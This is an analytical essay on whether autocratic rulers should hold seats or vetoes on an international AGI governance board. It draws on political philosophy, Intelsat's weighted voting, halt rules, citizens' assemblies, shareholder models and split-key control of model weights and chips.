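The UN Charter bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members". The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel expressed the same idea in 1758, when he wrote that a small republic is as sovereign as the most powerful kingdom, just as a dwarf is as much a man as a giant. Equality protects weak states from strong ones. If members could judge which governments deserved a vote, the strongest would dominate the judging and excuse their friends. For example, after Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in 1979, the United States and China helped the Khmer Rouge keep the country's UN seat, even though the regime had killed well over a million people.

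Sovereign equality has never required equal votes, however. The same Charter gives five countries a veto, and the IMF weights votes mainly by money. Sovereign equality supports giving every state some standing on an AGI board, but that is much less than a veto.

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls argued that liberal democracies should accept some non-democracies, which he called "decent" peoples, as equal members of international society. A decent people does not attack others, respects basic human rights, has a legal system that its officials sincerely believe serves the common good, and consults its members through the groups they belong to. It need not hold competitive elections, but its officials must listen to dissent and answer it. Rawls argued that peoples, like individuals, want respect, and that denying it to decent peoples would cause bitterness and discourage reform from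 within.

Rawls's argument does not cover a dictator who decides alone. He did not count even a "benevolent absolutism" as decent, because it respects human rights but gives its people no meaningful role in political decisions. On his view, a monarchy that really consulted its subjects might qualify for an equal seat. China would struggle to qualify because of its mass detention of Uyghurs.

A more practical argument for giving autocracies a seat is that their people would have to live with AGI too, and a bad representative may be better for them than none. A dictator usually wants to prevent an AI accident in his own country, and he wants a share of the profits, some of which may reach the public. At WAICO's launch, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation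 organization* (2026).

Leaving powerful states out is also dangerous. MacAskill writes that a democratic coalition would be less legitimate than a UN-led project and less likely to include China, which could lead to racing or conflict. He still prefers the coalition because it is more feasible, makes fewer concessions to authoritarian countries and is less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council. In the same note, he suggests that some countries could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war to stop the United States from building AGI alone. China could make the same threats against a democratic coalition.

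This seems the strongest argument for including autocracies, but it applies only to those that could race or fight, so it gives China a much better claim to a seat than Laos. China might settle for less than an equal vote, though nobody can know how much less before the negotiations.

### The case against

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane argue that the consent of states is not enough to make an international body legitimate. Many governments do not represent their people, so their consent cannot show that their people agree. Weak states may also consent because they have no real choice. Buchanan and Keohane ask for the continuing consent of democratic states, and for evidence that the body avoids serious injustice, does more good than the feasible alternatives, keeps to its stated purposes and gives outsiders enough information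 to check these things.

Whether an autocrat agrees or objects therefore has little effect on the legitimacy of an AGI board. Members can still include him under this standard, and they might want his signature because he controls chips or an army. That control gives them a reason to bargain with him, but it doesn't show that he represents anyone.

Thomas Christiano reaches a similar conclusion from his theory of democracy, in which elections matter because they publicly treat citizens as equals. In *Democratic Legitimacy and International Institutions* (2010), he argues that fairly bargained agreements between democracies can draw legitimacy from their citizens, who have an equal say in choosing the governments that negotiate. A dictator's agreements lack this source of legitimacy because the citizens have no such say.

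Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a head of state can commit his country by virtue of his office, whether or not anyone elected him. The moral objection is that his subjects have no duty to accept a deal they had no part in making, even if it legally binds their country.

The argument also causes some trouble for democracies, because an American President can instruct a delegate to the UN without asking Congress. If an AGI board worked the same way, Americans would have little more say over a particular vote by their delegate than Russians would over one by theirs. But Americans could vote the President's party out at the next election, and they chose him knowing that he would have this power. That gives the delegate's vote some authority, though less than if Congress had debated it.

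### Could a dictator's veto protect his people?

Defenders of equal seats can reply that a veto is useful to a population even when a dictator holds it, because he may stop foreigners from dominating his people even if he doesn't speak for them. Whether he does so depends on how a proposal affects him as well as them.

| | Helps the population | Harms the population |
|---|---|---|
| Helps the ruler | He votes yes | He votes yes, and the veto is no protection |
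| Harms the ruler | He vetoes it, and they lose a benefit | He vetoes it, and they are protected |

A dictator's veto can sometimes protect his subjects. If the other members wanted to take over his country's data centres without paying, he would object, and most of his subjects would probably be glad. But he might accept the same plan in return for a private payment. He would also have reason to veto a ban on AI systems loyal to one person, even though the ban would protect his subjects from him. With AGI, such a veto may be the greater danger.

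A seat may be little help even to a ruler who sincerely defends his country. Haile Selassie, the emperor of Ethiopia, was close to an absolute monarch when Italy conquered his country in 1936. He asked the League of Nations for help in person and spoke for his people as well as any elected leader could have, but the other members ended their sanctions against Italy within weeks. Similarly, a veto on an AGI board could stop the board from acting, but it could not stop a member from using its own AI systems or army outside the board.

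Members could protect a population without giving its ruler a veto. MacAskill's draft treaty would promise countries in good standing that nobody in the project will use AI to violate their sovereignty or persecute people on their soil. This promise covers the bottom-right case without letting the dictator block anything else, but it depends on the stronger members keeping it. The League's members did not keep their promise to preserve Ethiopia's independence when Italy invaded in 1935.

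## Can a board be designed so that no single ruler holds a veto?

Writing a voting rule without vetoes is easy. If a decision needs a fraction *q* of the votes, a member can block it alone only by holding more than 1 − *q* of them. On a board that decides by two-thirds, no member has a veto unless it holds more than a third of the votes. It is harder to persuade the most powerful governments to accept such a rule, and to stop a ruler from regaining a veto some other way.

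### Votes in proportion to use

Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill modelled his AGI project, weighted its members' votes by how much they used the system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the founders estimated use from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

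When Intelsat was founded in 1964, the United States held 60.1% of the votes by Forethought's account, or 61% according to the agreement itself. The founders' shares shrank in proportion as other countries joined, but the newcomers could never hold more than 17% between them. The American share could not fall below 50.5%, so the United States could always block a decision. On fourteen important subjects, it also needed support from members with another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European government had to agree. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days over certain matters, such as the budget or a launch, the requirement fell to 8.5% and the Europeans could no longer block the decision by themselves. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

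Authoritarian members could block almost nothing. Under the 1964 agreement, Franco's Spain had 1.1% of the votes and Salazar's Portugal 0.4%. Blocking an important decision that the United States supported took more than 26.5% of the votes, so the two dictators would have needed most of western Europe to join them. Rulers who joined later were no better off, since blocking took about 37% once the newcomers reached their 17% limit.

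This arrangement left only the United States with a veto. The permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the US share at 40%, which would still have been enough to block a two-thirds vote. But they also let a substantive decision pass if all but three of the governors on Intelsat's board voted for it, whatever their shares. Even the largest member then needed three allies to block a decision.

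An AGI board could usefully copy that clause, though a rich ruler might buy his way around it. Under MacAskill's plan, a country gets a governor once it holds more than 1% of the investment, so a ruler could gain the allies he needed by paying for three friendly governments to buy that much. Counting only governors with larger shares would make this more expensive. Weighting votes by use has a similar weakness, because a ruler could order his ministries and state companies to use the system more.

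The United States accepted the 1973 terms partly because everyone expected its technological lead to shrink. MacAskill's draft treaty is also interim, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The American lead might have grown by then, and Forethought concedes that if the United States expected this, it would be less willing to trade away later influence.

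### Easy to stop, hard to start

A board should sometimes let one member halt work, because waiting for two-thirds of the votes could be disastrous if a training run starts to go badly wrong. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that, in a project the US government runs alone, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through one designated official. Longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval, perhaps starting with a written justification within the hour, and a board would have the final say on resuming. Going ahead would be much harder, because the board would have to approve each new stage by a supermajority, including the start of training, internal use of the model and any expansion of its access to other systems.

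On an international board, one member might be able to halt training for three days, and three members for a month. A longer halt would need a majority, and a deployment would need two-thirds. A dictator with one seat could then interrupt the project, but he could not release a model or change its instructions on his own. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that someone might use safety as a cover for sabotage, and expects that requiring senior approval for pauses of more than an hour would reduce the risk. This safeguard is less reassuring among states, because the project cannot sack a ruler's delegate for raising false alarms.

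A few days' delay does little harm if nobody else is building AGI, which is the situation both draft designs try to create. It could be dangerous if a rival outside the project is close behind, or if the project urgently needs to repair a model that hospitals and power grids already use. The charter would also have to define a halt. Withdrawing a deployed model seems like one, but counting it as a halt would let a ruler who can order halts alone shut down a service that his neighbours depend on.

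A ruler could also sell his cooperation. Suppose a halt costs the project $50 million a day. A three-day halt would cost the other members $150 million, so a ruler who did not care about the project could demand almost that much for not calling one. If he could call another as soon as the first ended, he would have a permanent veto and could keep charging the others for not using it. Something like this happened in the Polish-Lithuanian parliament, where from 1652 a single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign powers, including Russia and Prussia, bribed deputies to do so, and reformers abolished the right only in 1791.

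Limiting each member to one or two halts a year would end the repeated demands, though a ruler would then save his halts for the decisions where they would do the most harm. Objections could also lapse after a set period, as Intelsat's 60-day rule suggests. That would suit routine matters such as contracts, but it would be reckless for a decision to release a model's weights, because anyone who wanted the release could simply wait for the objection to lapse.

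### A second signature at home

The charter could require a second body in each member state, usually the legislature, to approve the country's votes on major decisions. Germany already requires the Bundestag's approval for some votes in favor at the European Stability Mechanism. To restrain a veto, the rule would also have to cover votes against a decision. The board could treat an unapproved vote against as an abstention and leave abstentions out of the count, so a German chancellor who wanted to block a decision would need the Bundestag's support.

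Requiring legislative approval for a veto would restrain leaders whose legislatures sometimes refuse them. In March 2003 the Turkish government asked parliament to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkey. Members voted 264 to 250 in favour, but 19 abstained, so the motion fell just short of the required majority of those present and the troops were not allowed in. By contrast, the upper house of Russia's parliament authorised the use of troops abroad by 153 votes to none on 22 February 2022, the same day Putin asked for it.

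A rule requiring a second national body to approve each state's vote would take the personal veto away from a German chancellor but not from Putin. If member states had equal seats, the rule would increase dictators' advantage. It would also slow democracies' decisions.

Requiring the consent of an opposition party would not solve the problem, because a ruler who controls elections can usually decide who opposes him. A week before the vote on troops, the lower house of Russia's parliament passed a resolution asking Putin to recognise two breakaway regions of Ukraine. The Communists, officially an opposition party, had drafted it.

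The board could instead accept approval only from legislatures with real power over the executive, a power that V-Dem's experts already rate. A country whose legislature scored too low could still vote yes, but its no vote would not block a decision. This might work if the affected rulers agreed to give up their vetoes, but China would have little reason to agree.

### Delegates who serve in a personal capacity

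The board's rules could also forbid governments from instructing their delegates. The national central bank governors on the European Central Bank's Governing Council vote as individuals, serve for at least five years and can challenge their dismissal in the EU's Court of Justice. Latvia suspended its governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, in 2018 after investigators accused him of corruption. The court overturned the suspension a year later because Latvia had not produced enough evidence.

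The evidence on whether nationals of autocracies vote independently of their governments comes mostly from the International Court of Justice, whose judges serve nine-year terms and can be removed only if their colleagues agree unanimously. Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found in 2005 that judges voted for their own country in about 90% of the cases that involved it. In other cases, they tended to favour countries similar to their own in wealth and political system. This does not prove that anyone gave them orders, because governments tend to nominate people who share their views, and judges from democracies favour their own countries too.

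Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether judges from autocracies vote independently. In March 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine by 13 votes to 2, with only the Russian and Chinese judges against. In January 2024 Julia Sebutinde of Uganda, which V-Dem has classed as an autocracy, was the only judge to vote against every measure the court ordered in South Africa's genocide case against Israel. Uganda's ambassador to the UN said Sebutinde did not represent the country's position. An autocracy's national can therefore vote independently, at least when the ruler has little at stake.

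Erik Voeten's 2008 study of the European Court of Human Rights found some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to favour their own governments. A long, non-renewable term and a pension paid by the board might therefore help, but they cannot protect a delegate from arrest. Meng Hongwei, a Chinese vice-minister, became president of Interpol in 2016 for a four-year term, but he disappeared on a trip to China in September 2018, and Interpol received his resignation within two weeks. A Chinese court later sentenced him to thirteen and a half years in prison for bribery, and he may well have been guilty.

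Secret ballots would make it harder for a ruler to punish a disobedient delegate. They would work poorly if decisions had to be unanimous, because everyone would try to guess who had cast a lone no vote. In democracies, they would hide delegates' votes from the public. A country might instead have several delegates, each free to vote differently. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider this option for a scheme that would build international rules into AI chips, but they expect governments to make their representatives vote as a bloc.

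### Seats for citizens

Some board seats could go to people whom no government appoints. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. They think companies and countries would rather slow down together than race, but only if they can trust one another to do so, which requires verification and a witness whom every side believes. They argue that evaluators who work for the companies and judge them by the companies' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival government.

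*How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an earlier essay by Landemore, describes how a global consultation could work. Chatbots would first ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, and live online discussions would follow. Local and national assemblies would then feed their conclusions into a global assembly. The UN would be the natural body to convene it. No ruler could veto the global assembly's conclusions. They would have moral weight, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but a ruler could still ignore them because no court could enforce them.

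Rulers would have more reason to interfere with the assembly if it had a binding vote on an AGI board. V-Dem estimated that 72% of the world's population lived in autocracies in 2024. A representative assembly of 1,000 people would therefore include about 720 whose governments could threaten them or their families. A police state could also decide who entered the lottery and who got a passport. Secret ballots would make controlling hundreds of people harder than instructing one delegate. The chatbot stage would have a different problem because the services Landemore has in mind, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, are not officially available in China.

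Assemblies are also slow. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that they could set limits in advance for officials who must respond to an emergency, and judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. For example, an assembly could decide when officials may deploy a model and leave daily decisions to the board.

### Seats for shareholders

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) would replace the board of states with one or more companies whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. He argues that property law is better established than any new treaty, and that foreign elites with money in the company would have less reason to sabotage it. In his example, a single country could hold perhaps 20% of the shares. If that also meant 20% of the votes, no country could block a decision alone unless the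 decision required more than 80% of the votes.

However, Bostrom's example also includes different classes of shares, with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the holders of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom calls the numbers illustrative and would restrict the more powerful classes, for instance to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Any limit meant to prevent a veto would have to apply to votes rather than shares.

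Sovereign wealth funds would be among the likely buyers, and some of them answer to a ruler or his family. The crown prince chairs Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati president's brother, chairs MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that has invested in OpenAI and xAI. Norway's fund invests under rules set by parliament and publishes its voting intentions before company meetings. A limit per country applies equally to both kinds of fund, and a ruler could try to exceed it by buying through relatives or foreign companies.

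Promises of independence are hard to rely on. When the Saudi fund led the purchase of Newcastle United, an English football club, in 2021, the Premier League said it had received legally binding assurances that the Saudi state would not control the club. In 2023 the fund's lawyers argued in an American court that it was part of the Saudi state and therefore had sovereign immunity. Selling such funds non-voting shares would be safer. A ruler might refuse to invest on those terms, but the company could probably find other investors.

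Bostrom's model would still leave the host government with a veto. The United States could block a product or stop the development of more advanced models, whatever the shareholders wanted. It would promise not to seize the company, but shareholders in Riyadh or Berlin could do little if a President broke that promise.

### Who holds the keys

A board's decision has no effect until somebody carries it out, so anyone whose cooperation is physically necessary can block it. Conversely, a veto on paper may be useless without physical control. After the Soviet Union broke up, an agreement of December 1991 required Russia's president to get the consent of Ukraine's president, among others, before using nuclear weapons. Some of the missiles were in Ukraine, but Moscow controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine's president probably could not have stopped a launch he objected to.

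Under Forethought's plan, six of the nine founders would have to agree to unlock the model weights. In general, if *k* of *n* keyholders must cooperate, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block the action.

| Keys needed, out of nine | Refusals needed to block |
|---|---|
| 9 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 9 |

Requiring fewer keys makes a veto harder to use, but lets a smaller group misuse the model. The number required should therefore depend on the action, with many keys needed to release the weights and few to shut down a dangerous model.

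Aarne and Petrie face the same choice in their scheme for AI chips, which would accept new rules only with the right cryptographic signatures. Either every member of a small group of major states or blocs must sign, or any *k* of *n* votes are enough. The rules would expire after a few months, and chips without an update would shut down. If everyone had to sign, one ruler could therefore disable the world's advanced AI chips by withholding his signature, and could demand concessions for it. The threat would be worse if he had secretly found a way to keep his own chips running.

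Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the existing rules when the group cannot agree on new ones. A ruler who refused to sign could then block new rules but not end the existing ones. But in a group of three, two members could use the same power against the third. Major states would also worry that a majority might write rules specifically to slow down their chips. Aarne and Petrie expect each major state to demand enough votes to block new rules by itself, even in the second version. The states with the most bargaining power, including China, would then have vetoes again.

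The kill switches in MacAskill's plan could give individual leaders a veto that isn't in the voting rules. If each founder's leader can use them alone, a leader who loses a vote by eight to one can threaten to shut down the data centres unless the others give way. The threat might not be credible, since his own country would lose too, but the others could not safely ignore it.

Bostrom suggests a safer mechanism, in which data centres keep running as long as enough countries regularly send them a signed message. If there were nine countries and at least four had to send messages, six would have to stop before the data centres shut down. The mechanism could still deter the United States from seizing the project, but no single leader could use it for blackmail.

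A state also keeps its key when its leader changes. If one of the founding democracies became a dictatorship, the dictator would inherit its key. Under the six-of-nine rule, the other eight keyholders could unlock the weights without him and encrypt them again with new keys. If all nine keys were necessary, they would need his help to do this.

Split keys mainly protect stored copies of the weights. A running model needs the weights in usable form inside the chips, where a government that controls the building might be able to steal them. That government could certainly shut the model down. MacAskill would put half of the project's computing power in the United States, where a President could cut off the electricity without a vote or a key, though he might later have to defend the decision in court.
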